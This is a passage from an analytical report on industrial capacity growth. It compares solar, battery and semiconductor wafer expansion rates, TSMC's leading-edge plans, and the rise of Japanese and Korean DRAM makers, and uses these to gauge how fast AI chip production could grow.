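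Polysilicon plants multiplied more slowly than the polysilicon row suggests, because cell makers cut their silicon use from 5.6 grams per watt in 2015 to about 2 grams in 2024. Measured in tonnes, polysilicon capacity rose from 750,000 in 2021 to 3.25 million in 2024, or 63% a year, compared with 87% in gigawatts. AI compute similarly grows faster than wafer production, and the figure in tonnes is the fairer comparison for a fab. Better cells also add a few percent a year to wafer, cell and module capacity measured in gigawatts.

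Growth rates are lower when measured over longer periods. The IEA reports that China added almost 115 GW of wafer capacity in 2021, which implies a world total of about 245 GW at the end of 2020.

| Period | What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | Wafer output | 60% |
| 2020–2023 | Wafer capacity | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | Wafer output | 43% |
| 2020–2025 | Wafer capacity | 38% |
| 2005–2015 | Panel demand | at least 35% |
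| 2011–2024 | Module output | 28% |
| 2011–2021 | Module output | 20% |

The best five-year growth rate is therefore about 40% a year, for both factory capacity and output. The best ten-year rate is harder to determine. Demand rose 20-fold from 2005 to 2011 and installations kept rising afterwards, so growth averaged at least 35% a year over the decade to 2015, though from a base of only one or two gigawatts. Growth over the decade to 2024 cannot have averaged more than 38% a year, because module output was already about 30 GW in 2011. About 35% a year is a reasonable estimate for both decades.

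The growth rates over these long periods combine data from sources that disagree about output. For 2021, the IEA counts 185 GW of modules, while IEA PVPS counts 257 GW of cells. An error of that size would change a three-year annual growth rate substantially and a thirteen-year one by two or three percentage points.

### Why the factories multiplied so quickly

A company that wants to make solar cells can buy the whole production line. The IEA counted almost 1,900 firms making solar manufacturing equipment in 2020, two and a half times as many as in 2007, and more than 700 of them were Chinese. In 2008 the ten largest equipment makers, all in Germany, the United States, Switzerland and Japan, had almost 90% of the market. By 2021 the ten largest were all Chinese and had a little over 45%. Their machines cost a quarter to a third as much as European and American ones. When orders surged, solar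 companies could buy from hundreds of suppliers, any of which could expand.

In most of the world, a cell or module factory also takes only 3 to 12 months from announcement to opening, so a company can see a shortage, order a line and sell panels while prices are still high. A company can start small too, since a 100-megawatt module plant needs just a few million dollars. By 2021, companies in 38 countries were assembling modules.

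Competition pushed all the solar manufacturers to build. Five companies held over 75% of solar wafer capacity, but none could keep the others out or hold prices up. Wafer makers' net margins ranged from about −5% to 10% over the decade to 2021. A producer with old lines had to replace them with newer, cheaper ones or lose its customers, even when the industry already had too much capacity. TSMC, which dominates advanced chipmaking, does not face this pressure.

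Local governments carried part of the risk of expanding solar manufacturing. China named solar a strategic industry in 2010, and its provinces and cities then subsidized manufacturers, according to Grist's *China's solar industry is losing money. The country is doubling down anyway*. Polysilicon and wafer plants also got cheap electricity, and power makes up over 40% of the cost of polysilicon. Land, construction and credit were cheaper too. The IEA found that polysilicon, ingot and wafer plants cost three to four times as much per megawatt in the United States, Europe and India as in China, partly because capital costs more there. Chinese display makers drew on similar local finance. National subsidies and targets secured much of the demand for solar panels.

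The last part of the mechanism is the fall in cost as the industry gained experience. ITRPV finds that the price of modules has dropped by 26% with every doubling of all the modules ever shipped. After n doublings, a price that started at P₀ becomes

P = P₀ × 0.74ⁿ

Cumulative shipments rose from 3.1 GW at the end of 2003 to 3,178 GW at the end of 2025. That is ten doublings, for which the formula gives a 95% lower price. Lower prices brought new buyers, whose orders paid for more factories, which lowered prices again.

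Some of the recent fall in solar panel prices came from manufacturers selling below cost, not from learning. A learning rate based on prices counts those losses as cost reductions. ITRPV's estimate of the rate rose from 24.9% to 25.8% to 26% over its last three editions, which include the years of below-cost sales.

### Polysilicon, the slowest stage

Polysilicon plants took 12 to 40 months to open, depending on the region, and then needed more time to reach full output. These delays have held back the whole industry twice.

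Solar installations doubled from 2003 to 2004 and grew another 30% in 2005. Polysilicon makers in Europe, the United States and Japan could not expand for another two to four years, and the price climbed from about $30 a kilogram in 2003 to almost $400 in 2008. A second shortage of polysilicon began in late 2020, after fires and closures at several plants. By the end of 2021 factories could make at least twice as many wafers, cells and modules as the world needed, but polysilicon was in short supply, and its price roughly quadrupled to $35 a kilogram.

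During that second shortage, the industry had 460 GW of module assembly capacity but only enough polysilicon to make 250 GW of panels. Surplus AI processors are similarly of little use without HBM.

Polysilicon production, the stage of solar manufacturing with the longest lead time, became the fastest-growing stage. Output rose 61% in 2023 and another 22% in 2024, and capacity more than quadrupled in three years. The delay in building plants kept prices high for about two years, but supply then overshot demand, and by the end of 2024 polysilicon sold for $4.42 a kilogram. This suggests that long building times can delay an expansion without keeping it slow, which bears on the view that they limit the growth of chip capacity.

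A polysilicon plant takes about as long to build as a fab. The IEA gives 12 to 40 months for polysilicon plants, and VerWey gives an average of 682 days for fabs. (The IEA counts from the announcement and VerWey from the start of construction, so fabs are somewhat slower than this comparison suggests.) A build time of about two years therefore does not by itself limit growth to 14%, provided that companies can equip many plants at once. Polysilicon makers could, because they use fairly conventional vacuum reactors and no single company controls the supply. Each reactor yields 150 to 700 tonnes a year, so a 100,000-tonne plant needs about 140 to 670 of them.

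### Idle factories after 2023

Capacity and output grew together until 2023 and then came apart. The table sets IEA PVPS's wafer output against year-end capacity.

| Wafers, GW | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at year end | 245 | 360 | 976 | 1,395 |
| Output | 168 | 233 | 682 | 804 |
| Output as a share of capacity | 69% | 65% | 70% | 58% |

The share of capacity in use hardly changed from 2020 to 2023, so the surge in output came from new factories, not from restarting old ones. That makes the surge better evidence of how fast capacity can grow than TSMC's 16% rise in shipments in 2025. But the IEA's lower output figures imply that wafer utilization was only 50% in 2021. If that is right, fuller use of existing lines explains part of the surge.

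In 2024 companies expanded solar wafer capacity by 43%, while output rose 18%. Output was 58% of year-end capacity, but this slightly understates how much of their capacity the factories used, because it counts lines that opened in December as if they had been available all year. Measured against the average of capacity at the start and end of the year, wafer factories ran at about 68%. Module factories used less of their capacity. They made 726 GW in 2024 with 1,405 GW of capacity, and in 2025 shipments were roughly flat at 706 GW, a little under half of what the lines could have made.

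Some of the idle capacity was unusable. The IEA estimated in 2022 that 30% to 40% of solar manufacturing capacity dated from before 2018 and might need upgrading to make current products. Cell designs have changed again since then, and the type of wafer the new designs need grew from 30% of the market in 2023 to 70% in 2024. Many of the factories counted in the capacity figures were therefore built for products that buyers no longer wanted. This also means the industry built more than the growth in total capacity shows.

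Prices fell until almost all manufacturers lost money. Modules dropped below 10 US cents a watt in May 2024. Five leading companies announced losses of up to $4.7 billion for 2025, according to PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026). Tongwei, JA Solar and LONGi forecast further losses totaling 10.6 to 12.1 billion yuan (about $1.5 to $1.8 billion) for the first half of 2026, according to Xiao (2026), *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*.

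Very little solar manufacturing capacity has closed in response to the oversupply. Polysilicon makers announced in August 2025 that they would cut production by a third. Regional governments that invested in the factories have been reluctant to shrink them, and Grist reports that companies kept building even as Beijing tried to stop the price war. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese factories could supply about twice world demand, and that capacity would double again if companies built everything they have newly announced. In September 2026 the government introduced standards on energy use and cost accounting to stop sales below cost, a move away from capacity growth as a goal, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026).

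The growth rates for solar manufacturing include a good deal of capacity built without orders from commercial buyers, and a chipmaker as cautious as TSMC is unlikely to build that way.

### How a solar factory compares with a fab

| | Solar factories | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Main process steps | 8–11 for a cell | thousands |
| Equipment makers | almost 1,900 in total | one for EUV machines |
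| Time to open | 3–12 months for cells and modules, 12–40 months for polysilicon | 2–3 years |
| Cost of a plant | a few million dollars for a small module line, $0.7–1.8 billion for a large polysilicon plant | tens of billions of dollars |

The polysilicon costs come from applying the IEA's estimate of about $60 million per gigawatt in China to new plants that can make 40,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Wafer plants cost about the same per gigawatt, and cell and module plants cost less, so building a gigawatt of capacity at all four stages costs less than $240 million. TSMC's 2026 investment budget of at least $60 billion would pay for at least 250 GW of new capacity at each stage, equal to over a third of the modules shipped worldwide in 2025.

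China invested more than $50 billion in solar factories from 2014 to 2021, less than TSMC plans to spend in 2026 alone. A province can keep a failing solar module maker in business for years, but leading-edge fabs cost so much more that few governments could do the same for a company with several empty ones.

A fab needs one to two years after opening to reach full output. Polysilicon plants also ramp up slowly, though they do so fastest in China, where companies have had the most practice.

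### Whether solar grew fast because panels are simple

If solar manufacturing expanded at a record pace because panels are simple to make, that record has little bearing on chips. Batteries offer a way to check this explanation. Their makers have to closely control the chemistry, particle size and purity of the materials, and most battery plants can take more than five years from opening to approach their rated output, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). That is longer than a chip fab takes to ramp up.

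World capacity for lithium-ion cells passed 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at the end of 2025, up about 30% from roughly 3.1 TWh at the end of 2024. China has over 80% of it. Sales of electric vehicle batteries reached 1.2 TWh in 2025, more than seven times the 2020 figure, which is growth of at least 48% a year. If battery factories used the same share of their capacity in 2020 as they do now, capacity grew at the same rate.

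Battery manufacturing grew slightly faster over five years than solar wafer manufacturing did in its best five, even though batteries are harder to make. It started from a low base of under 0.2 TWh, and its growth has since slowed to about 30%. Still, the comparison suggests that ease of manufacture is not the main reason for such rapid growth.

North American companies have had difficulty turning battery capacity into production. Not counting joint ventures with Asian producers, they owned over 35% of battery capacity in the United States in 2025 but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year. Even experienced producers increase output more slowly in regions that lack trained workers and nearby equipment makers who can fix problems quickly. Weak demand probably accounts for some of the idle American capacity, since carmakers have cut back their plans for electric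 vehicles.

Established Chinese producers did much better. CATL, the largest battery maker, earned operating margins of 10% to 15% from 2020 to 2024 and 18% in 2025, while solar companies were losing billions. When newcomers struggle to copy a product, the leader has money to build more factories. TSMC is in a similar position, and by this precedent its existing sites should be able to grow much faster than new chipmakers or new regions.

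Battery makers, like solar companies, left much of their capacity unused. Vehicles account for a little over 70% of battery deployment, so the total in 2025 was about 1.7 TWh, or roughly 40% of nominal manufacturing capacity. Slow ramp-ups at factories explain part of the gap, and overbuilding explains the rest. Using capacity to estimate battery supply would give more than twice the actual figure.

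Solar panel and battery makers did not have to wait for a machine that only one company makes. Their five-year growth rates of 40% to 50% are a fair guide for the parts of chip production that have several equipment suppliers, but are probably too high for any part that depends on ASML.

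## Long-run growth of semiconductor wafer capacity

The chip industry as a whole has expanded far more slowly than solar and battery makers did. Its wafer capacity has grown about 6% a year since 2022, a pace that doubles capacity in about 12 years. Leading-edge capacity, which AI processors need, has grown more than twice as fast.

Both rates come from SEMI, which counts capacity line by line. SEMI's latest *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 that had not yet started volume production. Fabs use wafers of several sizes, mostly 200 or 300 millimetres across (8 or 12 inches). A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so SEMI converts all sizes to 200 mm equivalents for its world total. Its separate forecasts for 300 mm lines count wafers without converting them. TSMC's capacity of 17 to 18 million 12-inch wafers a year is about 3.3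 million 200 mm equivalents a month, or roughly a tenth of the world total.

### Total capacity since 2022

The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from SEMI (2024), and the 2025 figure comes from a forecast SEMI (2024) published five months later. The others are calculated from SEMI's growth rates.

| Year | World capacity, million wafers a month (200 mm equivalents) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28.1 | |
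| 2023 | 29.6 | 5.5% |
| 2024 | 31.5 | 6.4% |
| 2025 | 33.7 | 7% |
| 2026 | 35.4 | 5% |
| 2027 | 37.5 | 6% |

SEMI publishes only headline figures and sells its full database to subscribers, so building a longer series requires combining sources that use different counting methods. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity grew about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while the company was gaining customers from other chipmakers. The industry probably grew faster when it was much smaller, as during the Japanese and Korean expansions of memory production.

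Of the five-year periods since 2022, 300 mm capacity grows fastest from 2022 to 2027, at nearly 9% a year if SEMI's forecasts hold. Chipmakers ordered many of those lines during the pandemic shortage, when carmakers in particular wanted more chips. SEMI (2023) reported strong growth in 2021 and 2022 and a slowdown in 2023, as demand for memory and logic chips weakened. AI orders then revived investment. Total world capacity grows more slowly because 200 mm lines, which make up about a quarter of the combined capacity by wafer area, expand little. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts their growth at 3% in 2026.

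The AI boom has barely changed total wafer capacity so far. In the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, SEMI (2022) forecast that 300 mm capacity would reach 9.2 million wafers a month in 2025. SEMI's mid-2025 forecast implies about 9.1 million (SEMI 2025). World capacity was therefore predictable three years ahead to within a few percent, even without knowing about the coming demand for AI chips.

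AI processors use too few wafers to affect total capacity much, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that money cannot speed up the chip industry. The four largest designers of these processors used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, or 33,000 a month, less than half a percent of 300 mm capacity. Doubling that number would have added less to the total than the rounding in SEMI's forecasts. High-bandwidth memory takes more wafers, but memory makers can get many of them by switching existing lines. AI demand should affect leading-edge logic capacity first.

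### Why output and revenue have grown faster

Chipmakers have increased output much faster than capacity in 2026. Suppliers shipped 13.4% more silicon by area in the third quarter than a year earlier (SEMI, 2026). Capacity is growing about 5%, so most of the difference probably comes from lines that ran below capacity in 2025 and from chipmakers restocking blank wafers.

Revenue has grown faster still. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide chip revenue to rise 92% in 2026, from $809 billion to about $1.56 trillion, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026). Memory accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase, with its revenue nearly quadrupling, mostly because prices have risen. SEMI (2026) expects memory makers to expand 300 mm capacity by only 2%, from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. They will spend $57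 billion on equipment in 2027, much of which must go to upgrading existing lines to store more data on each wafer, without adding wafers.

### Leading-edge capacity

In June 2025, SEMI projected that capacity on 300 mm lines would grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028, and that leading-edge capacity (7 nanometres and below) would grow 14% a year. Both rates are often quoted, the 7% as if it covered all chip capacity.

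| Leading-edge capacity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand 300 mm wafers a month | 850 | 982 | 1,160 | 1,400 |
| Growth per year since the previous column | | 15% | 18% | 10–11% |

The 14% annual rate is consistent with SEMI's stated total growth of 69%, though the rounded wafer counts in the table give 65%, or slightly over 13% a year. SEMI expected growth to be fastest in 2026 and much slower in the following two years, so applying 14% to every year up to 2028 will understate growth in 2026 and overstate it in 2027 and 2028.

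SEMI made this forecast before chipmakers raised their investment plans in 2026. It has since raised its forecast for logic capacity in 2027, so 14% is probably too low now. The slowdown after 2026 may also be partly due to forecasters counting individual fab projects, since companies have announced fewer of those that will open several years ahead.

### SEMI's newest forecast

SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects that 300 mm capacity will grow 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. That is only slightly faster than the 7% SEMI expected in 2025, although it expects chipmakers to spend 31% more on equipment for these lines in 2026 than in 2025. It puts the 2026 spending at $149 billion, up from the $133 billion it forecast in April (SEMI, 2026).

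Spending would reach about $227 billion in 2029, twice the 2025 level, while capacity grows by about 35% over the same period. Spending is better compared with the capacity added each year than with total capacity, because it pays for the additions. Between 2026 and 2029, yearly additions rise 43%, from about 630,000 wafers a month (7% growth) to about 900,000 (8% growth on a larger base), while yearly spending rises 52%. Even if an industry doubles both its yearly spending and the capacity it adds, its percentage growth will still be modest if its installed capacity is large. To grow 50% a year, 300 mm chipmakers would have to add about 4.5 million wafers a month in the first year, seven times as many as in 2026.

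SEMI forecast in October that 13 new 300 mm fabs or lines would start operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029*. A new line takes a year or two to reach full output, so most of the effect on capacity would come in 2028 and 2029.

The boom is less unusual in the number of fabs than in spending. Han (2026) reports in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* that SEMI's marketing chief counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030, or about 18 a year. VerWey's count of fabs on new sites averages about 20 a year from 1990 to 2020, though today's fabs cost far more and use larger wafers. SEMI expects spending on equipment for 300 mm lines to fall 6% in 2030 and then rise 9% in 2031.

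### TSMC's expansion plans

TSMC plans to expand its newest processes much faster than the industry average. In April 2026 Cliff Hou, one of its senior executives, told customers at a company event in Silicon Valley that capacity for the 2-nanometre process would grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. He expected capacity for the 3-nanometre process to grow about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). He put annual growth in packaging capacity above 80%. These rates come from press reports of his talk, as TSMC's (2026) release about the event covers only technology.

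TSMC is starting volume production of 2-nanometre chips at five fabs in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. It called this its most aggressive expansion ever and said it was doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026*, 2026). TSMC builds its large sites in phases, and it is building or converting nine a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four before (Shilov, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, 2026). Converted phases move lines from older processes to newer ones, so the nine phases add less total wafer capacity than nine new ones would.

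On TSMC's quarterly results call on 15 October, C.C. Wei said that yearly capacity for the 2-nanometre family will more than double in 2027 (张 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript). The April plan of 70% growth a year for two years would multiply capacity by 2.9. If capacity doubles in 2027, it needs to grow only about 45% in 2028 to meet that plan, so either growth will slow in 2028 or TSMC has raised its plan.

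Wei also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and said that nearly 20 fabs were under construction worldwide. TSMC kept its 2026 investment budget unchanged. Its finance chief, who in July had foreseen no bottlenecks, acknowledged that the supply of equipment was tight.

New lines now matter more because TSMC has used up its idle ones. It shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). That rate equals 17.9 million wafers a year, close to the top of the 17 to 18 million the company gave as its 2026 capacity. Some of the extra wafers came from improvements in existing fabs, so TSMC's true limit may be slightly higher than the published range.

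### Why a new process grows so fast

A new manufacturing process starts with almost no capacity. Engineers begin with one or two fabs, raise the yield, and then copy the equipment and settings to other fabs. The first few additions are large compared with existing capacity, so the growth rate is very high, but each new fab adds a smaller percentage as the process matures. Part of the demand for the new process replaces demand for the older one, as some customers move their designs over.

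TSMC's 2026 results illustrate this. Between the second and third quarters, its 2-nanometre process rose from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue, and its 3-nanometre process rose from 30% to 33%. If these shares are applied to total revenue, which is slightly larger than wafer revenue, 2-nanometre sales roughly tripled, from about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion, while 3-nanometre sales grew 28%, from about $12.1 billion to $15.4 billion. The 3-nanometre process still added more revenue, about $3.3 billion compared with $2.5 billion.

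Worldwide, too, SEMI expected capacity for the newest chips to grow much faster than the rest of the leading edge. It forecast that capacity at 2 nanometres and below would rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. Subtracting these figures from total leading-edge capacity implies that the rest would grow from about 780,000 wafers a month to no more than 900,000, or at most 5% a year.

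| Capacity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2 nm | 2026–2028 | 70% |
| World, 2 nm and below | 2025–2028 | at least 36% |
| TSMC, 3 nm | 2022–2027 | about 25% |
| World, 7 nm and below | 2024–2028 | 14% |
| World, all 300 mm lines | 2026–2029 | 8% |
| World, all wafer sizes | 2022–2027 | 6% |

The 70% growth rate is therefore a poor comparison for the record rates in solar wafers or aluminium, which cover whole industries. TSMC's 25% rate for 3-nanometre chips is more useful, because it covers five years and a process that already earns a third of the company's revenue. It is still higher than the growth rate of leading-edge capacity as a whole, because TSMC gets some of its 3-nanometre capacity by converting 5-nanometre tools.

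### How denser chips add computing power

A wafer made on a newer process yields more computing power. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next major process, A14, in 2028, about three years after its 2-nanometre process. It expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuits into the same area and to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power.

Suppose the world's leading-edge wafer output grows 14% a year for three years, and that every wafer moves from the 2-nanometre process to A14 in that time. Wafer output rises by a factor of 1.14³, or 1.48. Computing power rises by

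1.48 × 1.20 × (1.10 to 1.15) ≈ 2.0

so it doubles, growing about 26% a year, while wafer area grows 14%. The new process accounts for a little over 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

With both wafer growth and Dean's factor of 1.35 a year for all improvements in chips, AI computing power would grow about 54% a year, or 3.7-fold in three years, if AI's share of wafers stayed constant.

The gain from the new process alone is an upper estimate, because TSMC can't move every wafer to A14 in the year it starts production and is still building 3-nanometre fabs for 2028. Adding 20% more circuits at the same power per circuit also makes each chip use about 20% more electricity. A designer short of power could keep the old speed instead, and TSMC's figures imply that the denser chip would then use 10% to 16% less electricity than its predecessor. The next process, A13, is due in 2029 and brings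 a smaller gain. It shrinks chips by about 6%, so a wafer holds roughly 6% more of them.

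## Memory chip expansion in Japan and Korea, 1975 to 1995

Newcomers have also expanded very fast in the chip industry, even though chips may be harder to make than solar panels or aircraft. Around 1980, Japanese firms overtook the American companies that dominated DRAM, and in 1992 South Korea's Samsung overtook the Japanese. Both expansions partly took market share from older producers, so they are better evidence of how fast one group of chipmakers can grow than of how fast world production can.

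### Who made the world's DRAM

In 1973 Japanese firms sold $9 million of the type of memory that includes DRAM, out of a world total of $157 million, according to *Semiconductor Memory Markets*, a survey from the 1970s. In 1976 they sold $32 million out of $444 million. Their sales had grown 53% a year, compared with 41% for the world, but their share was still only 7%.

The table shows how shares of the DRAM market then shifted. The shares for 1978 and 1986 come from Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), the 1987 share from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and the 1996 shares from Mushkudiani's *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (2000).

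| Share of world DRAM sales | 1978 | 1986 | 1987 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 20% | not stated | not stated |
| Japan | under 30% | 75% | 80% | about 40% |
| South Korea | none | 5% at most | not stated | about 40% |

Most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM in the 1980s. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba withdrew between 1999 and 2001, though Hitachi and NEC first merged their DRAM businesses into a new company.

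### Bits, chips and wafers

Sales shares don't show how many factories each country had. Memory makers often report their growth in bits, the amount of data that their chips can store, which grows much faster than the number of wafers:

bits shipped = wafers processed × good chips per wafer × bits per chip

The first two factors give the number of chips, or units, shipped. The third depends on chip design. Each DRAM generation is named for the number of bits a chip holds, which is four times as many as in the last generation. The 1K chip (about a thousand bits) appeared in 1970 and the 16M chip (about 16 million) in 1991, which is 14 doublings in 21 years, or 59% a year. A company that always moved to the newest generation would have increased its bit output by 59% a year while making the same number of chips.

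The move from the 1M to the 4M chip shows how this works. The example below uses illustrative chip sizes and assumes a 6-inch wafer with 15,000 square millimetres of usable area, on which 60% of chips pass testing.

| | 1M chip | First 4M chip | Later 4M chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area, mm² | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 300 | 214 | 300 |
| Good chips per wafer | 180 | 128 | 180 |
| Megabits per wafer | 180 | 512 | 720 |

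The first 4M chips are larger than the 1M chips they replace, so a wafer holds only 2.8 times as many bits, and a company that wants to quadruple its bit output needs about 40% more wafers. Engineers then print finer patterns until each bit takes up a quarter of the area it did on the 1M chip. At that point the original number of wafers yields as many chips as before and four times the bits, though the company still has to buy new equipment to print the finer patterns.

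Wafer counts can also mislead, because wafers became larger over time. An 8-inch wafer has 1.8 times the area of a 6-inch one, so a factory that switched to the larger size could process fewer wafers and still make more chips.

Spending on materials gives a rough idea of how fast Korean wafer output grew. Mushkudiani reproduces industry figures in which Korean chipmakers' purchases of materials grew from $508 million in 1990 to $1,872 million in 1995, or 30% a year. Growth was fastest from 1992 to 1995, when it averaged 38% a year. These rates probably overstate the growth in wafer area, because newer chips need more processing steps and so more chemicals per wafer. If wafer output did grow 30% a year, bits per chip grew 59% a year, and the number of good chips per wafer stayed constant, Korean bit output roughly doubled every year.

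### How Japanese firms caught up

Until the mid-1970s, Japanese firms were consistently one generation behind in memory chips. By the time they could make the 4K chip, American firms were selling the 16K. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how they caught up by developing the 16K and 64K chips at the same time. They had a 64K chip in 1979, about when the Americans did, and had put more effort than the Americans into manufacturing methods. When the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

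The government supported this work through the VLSI Project of 1976 to 1980, named after very-large-scale integration, which means putting very many circuits on one chip. Five rival companies took part. The budget was about 72 billion yen, of which the state paid about 30 billion, according to *The Fab*, an unsigned online history. The project produced more than 1,000 patents, but the companies spent only 15% to 20% of the money in joint laboratories and did the rest of the work separately. Irwin thinks accounts of Japan's rise have exaggerated the role of industrial policy. Shin gives the project more credit, for directing the companies toward the next generation and toward production methods.

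Japanese firms also invested more of their income. When chip sales fell, the large Japanese electronics groups could keep building with money from televisions or telephone equipment, but most American DRAM makers sold only chips, so they cut investment. Between 1985 and 1987, American chipmakers' capital spending fell by about a third, from $2.8 billion to $1.9 billion.

| Capital spending as a share of sales | Period | Share |
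|---|---|---|
| American chipmakers | 1973–1978 | 12% |
| Japanese chipmakers | 1973–1978 | 18% |
| All chipmakers except Samsung | 1987–1992 | 21% |
| Samsung's chip business | 1987–1992 | 40% |
| TSMC | 2025 | 33% |

The share of revenue that TSMC budgeted for investment in 2025 is not far below Samsung's share in the years when Samsung took the lead. So if TSMC expands more slowly than Samsung did, the reason is probably that each new line costs much more, rather than that TSMC is unwilling to invest.

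### How Samsung expanded

Samsung's decision to enter the DRAM business looked reckless to many Koreans. A confidential report by the Korea Development Institute, a public research body, argued that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, income above $10,000 per person and a home market that bought half the output. South Korea met none of these conditions. Even in 1989, it exported about 90% of its chips.

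Korean companies bought much of the technology. They signed 53 licensing contracts between 1982 and 1986, 36 of them with American firms and 13 with Japanese ones. Samsung then shortened the gap with each generation:

| Generation | First introduced | Samsung's version developed |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | 1983 |
| 256K | 1982 | 1984 |
| 1M | 1985 | 1986 |
| 4M | 1989 | 1988 |
| 16M | 1991 | 1990 |

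Samsung's dates in the table mark the end of development, which comes before sales, so its lag was longer than it appears. Like Japanese firms before it, Samsung worked on two generations at once, the 4M and the 16M. It went from a finished 16M design to mass production in two years, while its rivals took three.

Samsung built its first fab just as quickly. Workers broke ground at Giheung, south of Seoul, in September 1983 and finished in six months, using heaters to dry the concrete, according to *Complacency is the biggest enemy*, a Korean newspaper column. The column gives the usual minimum as 18 months, while Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* gives the standard of the time as two to three years. Samsung sold its first 64K chips in 1984, so the fab was in production at most 16 months after construction began. Later Korean fabs took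 longer, averaging 620 days in VerWey's data. The Giheung fab shows that a company can cut construction time to a third of the normal length or less, at least for a much simpler fab than today's.

Samsung kept expanding when DRAM prices collapsed in 1985, while Daewoo, a rival Korean group, cut its chip project drastically and never recovered its position. The Korea Times (2009) reports that Samsung decided on a third line at Giheung, costing at least $340 million, while the first two were making heavy losses. Its parent group could cover those losses. The Korean chip industry also relied on loans, which paid for 80% of its investment until 1986. More than half of that borrowing came from domestic markets in which the state still played a dominant role.

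From 1988 to 1991 Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor. In 1992 it planned to spend $1.3 billion on new chip production, almost as much as its chip sales of $1.4 billion the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. Some of the money went to lines for 8-inch wafers, a larger size that Samsung adopted before its Japanese rivals. These lines were beginning to produce DRAM when Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992.

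A trade dispute also helped Korean firms. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that in effect set a minimum price for DRAM, and prices of 256K chips rose slightly over the next three years instead of falling as usual. The Korean firms used the income to recover their early investments.

### How fast costs fell with experience

DRAM makers got more out of each wafer as they learned. Early in a generation as many as 90% of chips could fail, and later fewer than 10% did. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this effect with quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price:

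cost = price × (1 − s / 1.8)

Here s is the firm's market share, and 1.8 is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. A firm with 18% of the market would have costs of 90% of the price. The formula assumes that each firm chooses how much to make while taking its rivals' output as given. Irwin and Klenow then estimated how cost changed with accumulated experience E:

cost ∝ E^β, so each doubling of E cuts cost by 1 − 2^β

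The estimates averaged 20% for each doubling and ranged from 14% to 29% across generations. The average is below the 28% that people in the industry often quoted, which came from average chip prices between 1964 and 1975.

In this model, a firm's experience is its own past output plus about 0.3 times that of other firms. A firm that had made 10 million chips while the rest of the world made 40 million would have experience equivalent to 22 million chips (10 + 0.3 × 40), more than half of it from others. Firms learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest.

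The average learning rate is more reliable than the estimates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, the average fell only to 18%, but the estimate for the 1M chip dropped from 18% to 1% and the one for the 4M chip rose from 19% to 32%. Experience and time increase together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also finds less learning in DRAM after accounting for firms that make several products at once.

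If the whole 20% came from better yields, each doubling of experience would give about 25% more good chips per wafer. Chipmakers today can gain less this way, because most chips on advanced processes already pass testing. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that learning comes from deliberate work on yields, and that some of that learning is lost when a company moves a process to another plant.

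Experience making one generation of DRAM did little to help firms make the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of seven cases, which helps explain how newcomers could displace experienced firms. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K chip while five left, and four entered with the 256K chip while three left. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found that experience did carry over between generations of EPROM, another kind of memory chip.

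### One entrant's growth and the world's growth

A producer that gains market share grows faster than its industry:

producer's growth = (1 + world growth) × (1 + growth in share) − 1

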